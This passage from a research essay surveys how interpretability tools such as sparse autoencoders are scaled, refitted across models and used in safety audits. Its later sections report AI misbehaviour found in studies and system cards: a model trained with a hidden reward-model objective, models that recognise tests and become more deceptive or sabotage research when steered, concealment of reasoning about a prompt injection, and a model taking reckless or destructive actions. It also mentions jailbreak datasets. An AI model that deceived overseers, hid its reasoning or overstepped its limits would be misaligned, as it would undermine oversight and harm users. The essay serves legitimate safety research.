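The parts also depend on each other. In March 2024, Anthropic reported that several training improvements from its earlier updates no longer helped much, because other changes had superseded them. Its views on ghost gradients, pruning and one of the optimiser's settings had all changed within two months of publication. The table omits all three because Anthropic adopted and dropped them between the two points it compares, but they were part of the work of getting from one to the other.

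## Refitting the tools for each new model

Besides the training recipe, whose parts the last section compared, a researcher interpreting a new model needs a trained dictionary, labels for its features and some findings about how the features work together. These all come from one model, so researchers must produce them again for each new model or find a way to carry them over.

### Why the recipe transfers and the dictionary doesn't

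Google DeepMind has published dictionaries for two generations of Gemma, its family of open models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes those for Gemma 2, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes those for Gemma 3. The recipe is largely the same, with the same JumpReLU activation, learning rate, batch size and starting values. The later version adds a penalty on features that fire very often, and it changes the sparsity penalty so that it pulls L0 towards a chosen target. The new sparsity penalty probably saves tuning, because the older one sets L0 only indirectly.

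*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses TopK and the same auxiliary loss weight, $\frac{1}{32}$, that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Almost all of the SAEs had a negligible number of dead features after training. But the team still adjusted the recipe for some models, filtering out very large activations to keep training stable. These occurred mostly on the first token of a text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

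A trained dictionary is a list of directions in one model's activation space. The residual stream has no natural axes, so there is no reason to expect a feature to have the same direction in two models trained from different random weights.

The triangle dictionary from the first section shows what goes wrong. Its directions lie at 0°, 120° and 240°. Suppose a second model has the same three features, all rotated by 60°, and its first feature is present with strength 2. The old dictionary encodes this one feature as two, $f = (1, 1, 0)$, and returns a vector of half the correct length, for a normalised error of 0.25. If the rotation is 120° instead, the reconstruction is perfect but every label is wrong, because each feature now has the direction that another had in the first model. A low error on a new model therefore doesn't prove that the old labels still apply.

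### How long the open suites took

Outside researchers depend on published suites, whose release dates give a public record of refitting. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) announced Gemma Scope in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* on the day Gemma 2 2B came out. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) covered one of Meta's models in *Llama Scope*. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added a suite for the chat versions of Qwen3, which Qwen-Scope had left out. Where only the month of a suite's release is clear, the table gives a range.

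| Suite | Model | Model released | Suite released | Gap in days | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 31 July 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 0 | over 2,000 for all sizes |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B and 27B | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 34 | (as above) |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | October 2024 | 70–100 | 256 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 282 | over 7,500 |
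| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 | late April 2025 | May 2026 | about 370–400 | 544, including Qwen3.5 |
| Qwen3 chat suite | Qwen3 | late April 2025 | June 2026 | about 400–430 | – |

The Gemma Scope 2 count is based on *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which lists 20 dictionaries for every layer. Gemma 3's five sizes have 188 layers in total, and each size has a base and a chat version, which gives 7,520 dictionaries, not counting the extra runs at selected layers. The Qwen-Scope figure is a similar sum over its layers and sparsity levels.

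DeepMind built Gemma Scope with compute equal to more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. The activations for eight billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations because keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Google DeepMind's launch post for the second suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the suite used about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first, and has more than a trillion parameters.

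Training time alone doesn't explain the 282-day gap. DeepMind's code processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131,072 features in 45 milliseconds on eight Google TPU chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, and many SAEs can train in parallel. The technical paper for Gemma Scope 2 is dated 16 September 2025, three months before the release, but it cites work from October, so it must have changed after that date. The second suite was also much larger than the first. By then the team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", according to its announcement, so the delay may have had more to do with priorities than with difficulty.

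The gap was zero for Gemma 2 2B because DeepMind had the weights before release, while He and colleagues had to wait for Meta to release Llama 3.1.

Cross-layer transcoders are harder to refit. With a fixed number of features per layer, their parameters grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the 270M and 1B models, so larger Gemma 3 models have transcoders that each imitate one layer, plus crosscoders that cover four layers. To reduce training compute, the team initialized each multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones. It picked features layer by layer, skipping any that closely resembled one already picked from an earlier layer. Most directions in the crosscoder it examined stayed fairly close to their starting values, so much of what the crosscoder learned was already in the single-layer dictionaries.

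### Using a base model's dictionary on its chat version

Developers make a chat model by training a base model further. Because this training starts from the base model's weights, the features should mostly keep their directions.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work on the chat version. They had the chat model write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with reconstructions from SAEs trained on either the base model or the chat model. The base SAEs raised the model's loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, though their reconstruction error was worse. The team guesses that chat training mostly changes how strongly old features fire and adds some new features that have little effect on the next token. If so, a reused base SAE may miss the behaviour that chat training introduced, which an auditor would probably want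 to see.

Earlier experiments on Mistral-7B had found that a base SAE explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own SAE. Those figures excluded activations with extreme lengths, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. Fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens fixed most of the problem and brought it to 65% with the extreme activations included. Training the chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens. Transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

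DeepMind later adopted fine-tuning as standard practice. McDougall and colleagues made each of their chat dictionaries by taking its base counterpart and training it further on Gemma's answers to real user prompts.

The result also holds for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (2026) inserted SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B into the instruction-tuned version and found that they transferred well at five of the layers tested, but not at the deepest one.

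### Reinforcement learning and pruning

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *SAEPO* (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and coding, while keeping frozen an SAE trained only on general web text. At the end, 94.3% to 97.1% of the base model's 1,000 most active features were still among the top 1,000. This overlap is high, but these features are probably the least likely to change, and the result comes from one small model.

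Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run, also changes the model's activations. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied DeepMind's published SAEs to pruned Gemma models. When a method called Wanda pruned half the weights of a Gemma 3 model, the unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7% and cut the number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. The loss of features is more worrying, because a researcher could easily mistake the SAE's poor fit for a change in the model.

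*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) has a sensible test for whether an SAE's dictionary is out of date or the model's representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary can't repair. It studies models that train on their own output, and evaluates each one with the original SAE and with a copy fine-tuned on the new model. Fine-tuning removes the extra error in the first case but not in the second.

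### Moving a dictionary to a larger model

Models of different sizes share no weights, and their activation vectors have different lengths, so moving a dictionary from one to another requires a translation step. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned this translation for pairs of models from the same family. The map $x \mapsto P_\downarrow x + b_\downarrow$ converts the large model's activations to the small model's space, and $x \mapsto P_\uparrow x + b_\uparrow$ converts them back. They trained each map to match the other model's activations on the same text, and trained the two maps to undo each other.

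Placing the small model's SAE between the two maps gives a new SAE for the large model:

$$W_e' = W_e P_\downarrow, \quad b_e' = W_e b_\downarrow + b_e, \quad W_d' = P_\uparrow W_d, \quad b_d' = P_\uparrow b_d + b_\uparrow$$

Each feature keeps its number when an SAE is moved to a larger model, so in principle it keeps its label too. But an SAE moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the new dictionary can't use more dimensions than the small model has, so it loses everything the large model represents in its remaining dimensions.

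The moved dictionary works better as a starting point. In going from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, Chen and colleagues reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than when they started from random weights, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved. Chen and colleagues assume that the activations are already on disk, so their estimates leave out the computation needed to collect them. The two models are also tiny and were trained on the same data, so it's unclear whether the saving would be as large between two generations of a commercial model.

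Individual features also transferred unevenly. When Chen and colleagues moved directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language, some worked about as well as the large model's own directions and others hardly worked.

### One dictionary for several models

Another approach trains one dictionary for many models instead of moving dictionaries between them. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps the activations of four models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) into a shared space and trains a single TopK SAE there, with 32,768 features. The shared SAE was 93.8% to 98.8% as useful as SAEs trained separately for each model. It could also be used with a fifth model, OLMo, without retraining.

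This result looks better than it should for two reasons. The score uses the same lenient zero baseline as the GPT-4 dictionary's 98.2%. The study also trained the shared SAE on only 400,000 activation vectors, and the separate SAEs on the same amount of data. Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion tokens per dictionary, 10,000 times as many. Fully trained separate SAEs might have a much larger lead over the shared one.

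*SharedSAE* (2026) also learns one dictionary for several models, but claims only that this is possible for the models it tested. The idea that all good models converge on the same representation serves only as background in the paper, because other researchers dispute how far the convergence goes.

Crosscoders can estimate how many features two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary (dense) model with a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts on each token. The two models were trained separately from scratch. A feature counted as shared if the lengths of its directions in the two models did not differ too much. By this rule, 18,940 features were shared and 910 belonged only to the mixture of experts.

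The cut-off matters a great deal here because the features didn't fall into the clear groups usually seen with a base model and its chat version. The method also has biases. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features, and tests a design that reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared features so that the rest can specialise. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite error, in which the sparsity penalty makes a feature look unique to a chat model although the base model has it too. The share of common features is therefore probably high, but 95% is not a reliable estimate.

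### Whether labels and circuits turn up again

Nobody seems to have measured how often feature labels from one commercial model still hold for its successor. The closest evidence is the 94% to 97% figure for reinforcement learning, which concerns a single model, and Bricken and colleagues' comparison of two one-layer models.

There is more evidence on circuits. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which similar circuits recur across models and sizes. Its example is the induction head, the kind of attention head that completed "Aunt" with "Sally" earlier. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) were 52% to 82% similar in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families.

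It is hard to know whether 52% is low, because circuits vary a lot even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task in the same model. The average overlap between their most important connections, measured as the number in both circuits divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. The choice of method matters even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used two attribution methods on the same tasks and models, and their circuits overlapped by only 0.23. The circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56. A researcher who changed both the model and the method could therefore find a known circuit again without recognising it.

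Low overlap can also hide a shared mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five Pythia models, treating common and rare tokens separately. The circuits had different structures but did the same computation. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. Counting matching connections would therefore understate how much of an old finding survives in a new model. A better test is whether the old explanation still predicts the effects of interventions.

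### How much refitting adds to the lag

Interpretability tools have to be refitted for every new model, though the 230-day move from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't have to be repeated. Refitting them for Gemma 3 took 282 days, longer than that original move and longer than the 258 days between the first Gemma 2 models and Gemma 3. At that pace, a full suite of tools can arrive after the next generation of models.

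The Gemma 2 dates suggest a much shorter minimum refitting time for developers. An audit may also need only one good dictionary at one layer, whereas an open suite covers every layer. Outside groups must first wait for the weights, and the time they need after that depends mostly on their staff and computing budgets.

Fine-tuning an existing dictionary is the best-tested way to save computation, but the evidence is limited to versions of the same model. Between models of different sizes, the largest demonstrated saving is about half the training computation, and it has been shown only on very small models. Shared dictionaries could save more if they perform about as well as separate ones trained on billions of tokens.

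Researchers still have to check their findings again on the new model, whichever of these methods they use. Starting from an old dictionary keeps the feature numbers, so the old labels provide an easy first guess, but training can change what a feature means. Each circuit also needs new interventions on the new model, and adding chips doesn't reduce the time a person needs to read an attribution graph.

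## From demonstration to working use

Researchers can refit an interpretability tool to every new model without anyone relying on its results. A tool is in working use only when someone bases a decision on its output. We count a case as working use if customers are using the model or are about to, and if the finding behind the decision would lose much of its support without the tool.

These conditions cover both a developer that publishes an audit finding and carries on as planned, and one that delays a release or changes how it trains the model because of the finding. The second case is much stronger evidence that the tool matters.

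### An audit with a planted answer

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they deliberately trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, even where those scores were mistaken. Reward models are the automatic graders that developers use in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAE features, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

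We can't tell from the experiment how much the SAE contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the model's internals. In an online discussion soon afterwards, Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query, had been a good baseline. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools was easier than the team had realised. So SAEs can help auditors find a hidden objective, but these auditors may not have needed them. An outside auditor without the training data might need them more.

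The experiment does not count as working use because the team built the model for it, and nobody had to decide whether to deploy the model.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Later that month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants to do something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, which computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the activation vector $x$, with $w$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. The team compared it with probes that could use only $k$ SAE features. The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

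The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its refusals) to some harmful requests. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words they contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set.

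The linear probe, applied to layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUROC (the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

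One further test explains part of the failure. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of on $x$. Since $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, the probe's score is

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = (w \cdot b_d + b) + \sum_i f_i \, (w \cdot d_i)$$

This probe can therefore use every feature at once, so any loss must come from information missing from the reconstruction. The loss was about 0.001 on the training data. On unfamiliar data, it was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means the probe ranks roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000.

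The team could not tell why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the directions that matter. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting the number of features gives no protection against them.

SAEs did help clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training any probe. The linear probe benefited from this cleaning, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE.

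After these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone wouldn't have justified the change, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering and for removing knowledge from models, and known flaws in the features had accumulated. The team guessed that the field was putting too much effort into SAEs and doubted that transcoders would make a major difference soon. It didn't call SAEs useless, and nine months later DeepMind published the second Gemma Scope suite.

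### SAEs against simple baselines

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked SAE probes on many datasets and reached a similar conclusion. SAE probes sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes won mainly when many labels were wrong and possibly when examples were few. The benchmark is not fully independent of the DeepMind study, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both.

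*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked hard enough on a simple alternative, which is a reason to be wary of early success stories. One of these results was spotting accidental differences in a dataset, the one clear success for SAEs at DeepMind. Kantamneni and colleagues could do this without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

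In one exception, cited by Smith and colleagues, Bricken and others at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse. These probes took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so they could use evidence scattered through it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach can beat a probe on a single token but doesn't consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

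The best-known comparison of steering methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction, and on including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. SAEs did worse than even simple baselines, and asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked much better than any form of steering.

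In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs because their features had poor labels. They relabelled the features of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic. A feature qualified for a label such as "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering then roughly matched LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but it still did worse than prompting.

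The result shows that good labels matter, but the method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and labels. It therefore measures how well steering works when a suitable feature exists, not how often the dictionary has one for the concept a user needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be less useful in production than in research.

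*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines the features more directly, using artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this artificial data, but the result adds to the evidence that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right features.

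### The case for discovery

Marks objected to what DeepMind concluded from its probes. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task, because the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts. He thought that hypothesis might have been true but was not really a claim about SAEs. Nanda replied that a tool justified on practical grounds should work on practical tasks, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts. He agreed that SAEs looked best for discovery and generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether these uses should be the field's central focus.

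I find Marks's point convincing, though limited. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for. An SAE can show that a model has learned to represent something nobody thought to look for. Probing benchmarks can't measure this advantage because they specify in advance what to look for.

Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in such unanticipated discoveries. He sees more value in problems where no available data separates the unwanted reasoning from the wanted kind. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to use gender as a clue. In "Sparse Feature Circuits", he and others removed the gender-related features without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks said this made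 him less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases, but he did not say that the problem was the wrong one for interpretability.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: is the model behaving well because it recognises the test?

A system card is a technical report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic published the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the week before 6 October 2025. The card introduced mechanistic interpretability audits, according to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*.

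The model often remarked during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. If recognising tests makes a model behave better, good test results may overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an investigation in three steps:

1. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model, saved during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It checked that the SAE's error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots.
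2. It compared an early snapshot with the final model and ranked features by how much their activation had risen on test scenarios. A feature for fake or suspicious content came first in two sets of scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave.
3. It steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested, and measured how its behaviour changed.

Ten of the 14 directions were SAE features. The team got the other four without an SAE, by subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on a sentence with the opposite meaning. One such pair was "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario".

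Steering made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made it behave worse. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. The rate stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime, and on a set of artificial temptations it never exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive and in some cases exceeded that rate.

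The SAE mattered most in the second step, where comparing snapshots showed which features had grown during training without anyone specifying them in advance. The directions found by subtraction also changed behaviour, and steering along one led the model to delete incriminating files it would normally have refused to delete. Steering along random SAE features at the same strength had smaller effects than the strongest of the chosen directions, which makes it less likely that the changes were just general damage.

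The features explained little of the model's natural behaviour. The team ran 100 scenarios ten times each on the earlier snapshot, and the activations of four features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance.

This case meets the conditions for working use because Anthropic reported an audit finding about a commercial model, and a key part of that finding relied on an SAE. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. If steering had shown that the model behaved much worse than its predecessors, the favourable test results would have been hard to trust. The audit could therefore have affected the release, although its result was reassuring. Anthropic called the work an initial effort and recommended making such audits a standard part of pre-release testing.

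### Claude Opus 4.5: ignoring instructions and hiding it

The next case began when an automated auditor gave an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results, which reported, among other things, that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and told the user about progress in interpretability instead.

Anthropic examined the conversation with an SAE of about 3 million features. Features for prompt injection, an attempt to take control of a model through outside text, fired on the fake results. Features for ignoring such attempts and for holding back one's true thoughts fired before the answer. Anthropic inferred that the model had recognised a manipulation attempt and treated its own silence as concealment. It then found the same pattern in a sample of conversations from the model's training.

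The team checked this interpretation by having the model continue the conversation as the user or analyse it as an outside document. In 12 of 30 such analyses, the model raised the possibility that the answer was uncooperative or deceptive. This check did not need an SAE, but the team relied on feature activations to link the behaviour to a wider pattern in training.

Another finding is harder to interpret. A feature that Anthropic labelled "fraud/deception" fired when users asked the model to play a human character, including in one harmless exercise. Anthropic suggested that training a model to adopt human roles might reinforce its internal representations of deception. But Anthropic also reported that the feature often fires on text in which someone assumes a false identity, so it might represent pretending to be someone else, whether for fraud or roleplay. Robert Huben's warning about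 feature names applies here.

Anthropic said the concealment finding called for further research into how it trains models to resist prompt injection. Of the cases described here, this comes closest to changing how a developer trains its models, but it is an intention to investigate rather than a documented change. Anthropic based its formal decision about safeguards for Opus 4.5 on tests of dangerous capabilities.

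### The system cards of 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was using several interpretability tools side by side. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The case studies include misreported tool results and unexpected switches between languages. The team also repeated the experiments on test awareness and the comparison of training snapshots.

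Opus 4.6 was better at concealing sabotage than earlier models and took too much initiative when operating a computer. Anthropic wrote that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour were large enough to affect its deployment assessment. Its safety policy required a separate decision about how strict the safeguards should be. The CEO and the officer responsible for the policy based that decision mainly on capability tests. The hardest question was whether the model could automate AI research, and because benchmarks could no longer settle it, Anthropic relied on staff impressions and an employee survey.

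In April 2026, Anthropic applied similar methods to Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, the team trained an SAE at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered most for its behaviour, including features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Nine days after the Mythos system card, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 presented such analyses as routine. Suppressing Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested increased its deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model.

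Later cards kept interpretability in the main assessment. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, republished as *Claude Fable 5*, cites interpretability analyses in its summary of how well the models behave. The same summary includes the finding that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

These uses differ from the tasks on which SAEs lost to simple baselines. Anthropic mainly used features to suggest explanations for odd behaviour, rather than to classify prompts or steer a product, and then tested some of those explanations by other means. There is less evidence about whether SAEs are the best tool for this, since the cards don't report how often a simpler method would have suggested the same explanation.

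### Use outside the laboratories that built the tools

Published measurements from outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly describe research tasks. Smith and colleagues list a few successes with clear comparisons to baselines, but consider most of them niche or contrived. One relied on a feature for recognising regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), which SAEs probably capture easily. They also saw signs of promise in removing concepts from image generators and in generating hypotheses about labelled collections of text.

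Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments need only one high-end chip for less than a day on most forums, so groups without a large budget can use published dictionaries. But their measurements concern steering quality on an open model, not a decision about whether or how to deploy it. The same is true of the benchmarks by Kantamneni and colleagues. This evidence doesn't give a date for the first working use outside the large developers.

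### Dating the first working use

The table counts from the October 2023 paper for SAEs and the June 2024 paper for transcoders as their toy-scale starts. The working-use dates are the latest possible, because Anthropic did the analyses before publishing the cards and may have used the tools earlier without reporting it.

| | SAEs | Transcoders and attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Toy-scale demonstration | 4 October 2023 | 17 June 2024 |
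| Frontier demonstration | 21 May 2024 | 27 March 2025 |
| First working use | about the start of October 2025 | early February 2026 |
| Toy scale to frontier | 230 days | 283 days |
| Frontier to working use | about 16 months | about 10 months |
| Toy scale to working use | about 24 months | about 20 months |

The SAE date is better supported because the Sonnet 4.5 card describes the experiments and a finding that depended on them. The abstract of the Opus 4.6 card groups attribution graphs with two other tools, so it's less clear how much any one finding depended on a graph. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic still listed circuit-finding methods as something future research might use to explain the model's awareness of tests.

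For SAEs, going from a frontier demonstration to working use took about twice as long as going from a toy model to a frontier model. For attribution graphs, the two steps took about the same time. Attribution graphs may have benefited from auditing practices that Anthropic had already developed with SAEs, but two cases from one company aren't enough to establish this.

By October 2025, Anthropic had also eliminated the delay between releasing a model and publishing a first look inside it. The Claude 3 Sonnet features had appeared 78 days after that model's release, but Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 findings in the card released with the model. It could do this because it trained one SAE during post-training and reused it on other snapshots.

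## What the lags imply about how early to start

Someone deciding when to begin work on an interpretability tool could use these two histories as a guide. The argument for an early start has four premises:

1. SAEs and transcoders each took eight to nine months to get from a toy-scale demonstration to a frontier demonstration.
2. Working on small models first shortened the total time.
3. Later methods will take about as long.
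4. AI capabilities grow by a known amount over that period.

If all four are true, researchers must start work on a tool eight to nine months before the models it is meant for arrive, when the best existing models are still weaker by a predictable factor. That is a minimum, because working use came 20 to 24 months after the toy-scale demonstrations.

### Two cases, mostly from one laboratory

The lags of 230 and 283 days are reliable as gaps between publication dates, given a choice of starting papers, but they are much weaker evidence of how long the next method will take to scale. Anthropic produced the frontier demonstration both times, and its transcoder project built on what the team had learned from SAEs. OpenAI published its GPT-4 autoencoder 16 days after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which suggests that a second laboratory could move at a similar speed. But OpenAI was working on the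 same kind of tool in the same months, so its result is weak evidence of how long a different tool would take.

The lags also reflect how few people were doing the work. Anthropic had 17 people on interpretability in April 2024, about a third of the roughly 50 full-time positions it estimated for the whole field. Its main teams covered dictionary learning, attention and circuits, so only some of the 17 worked on SAEs. Even if all 17 had worked only on SAEs between the one-layer paper and the Sonnet paper, the total would have been less than 11 person-years. A project that small might have gone faster with more people or stalled if a few had left.

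More staff wouldn't have shortened every part of the wait, though, because nobody could have published Claude 3 Sonnet's features much before the model's release. A bigger field can more easily try several methods at once than speed up any one of them.

### Methods that have no end date

Lags can be measured only for methods that reached a frontier model, which leaves out several approaches to the same problem that Anthropic abandoned. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models with sparse activations, which they at first expected to work with some loss of performance. SoLU was an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, but Anthropic later judged it to be the wrong approach. The team also worked for years to remove layer normalisation, the rescaling step that complicates attribution, but still had to freeze that step in its 2025 attribution graphs.

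Some methods are neither successes nor failures. In April 2024, Anthropic proposed training dictionaries on a feature's effects as well as its activity. The proposal added a penalty on each feature's estimated influence on the language model's loss,

$$\alpha \sum_i \left| f_i \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}{\partial f_i} \right|$$

so that few features would matter for any given prediction. It also added a term that penalised any influence the dictionary failed to capture. In a quick test on a one-layer transformer, the features looked about as good as ordinary ones. Anthropic didn't regard the test as decisive and planned to return to the idea, perhaps after a few months. The recipe it published in January 2025 has no such penalty. For an idea like this one, the clock started and nobody has recorded when, or whether, it stopped.

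Papers about successful scaling can make the typical lag look much shorter than it is, because they leave out the methods that haven't scaled. Suppose researchers start ten methods, two reach a frontier model after eight and nine months, and the other eight still haven't after three years. The two that scaled took eight and a half months on average, but the median lag for all ten is more than three years.

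If each method has a one-in-five chance of scaling, starting a single method early still leaves an 80% chance of having no method that scales. Eleven independent methods would give about a 91% chance that at least one works ($1 - 0.8^{11}$). Real methods are less independent, because many of them assume that features are directions, and nobody knows the true success rate. Still, if most methods fail, starting several matters at least as much as starting one early.

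### Whether the small models saved time

The best evidence that small models helped is that scaling laws like those measured on a four-layer transformer guided the training of the largest Sonnet dictionary. Small models also let researchers check basic assumptions with little compute. In one Anthropic experiment on a four-layer model, Jack Lindsey set features to zero or doubled them and compared the rise in loss with that from equally large changes in other directions. His preliminary result was that the model responded to features more than one would expect by chance. Ameisen and colleagues developed their graphs on an 18-layer model before the companion paper applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

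Some fixes, however, didn't carry over to larger models, such as ghost gradients and the recipe that had almost eliminated dead features on small transformers. The time spent on them may have been wasted, or the team may have learned from them what to try next.

Nobody has tested whether starting on small models saves time by comparing two similar teams working on the same method, one of which starts directly on a large model. Anthropic's project is far from such a comparison, since the team was extracting features from models with billions of parameters within four months of the one-layer paper. The evidence supports the claim that small models were useful for choosing settings and testing ideas with little compute, but it doesn't show that the frontier result would have come later without them.

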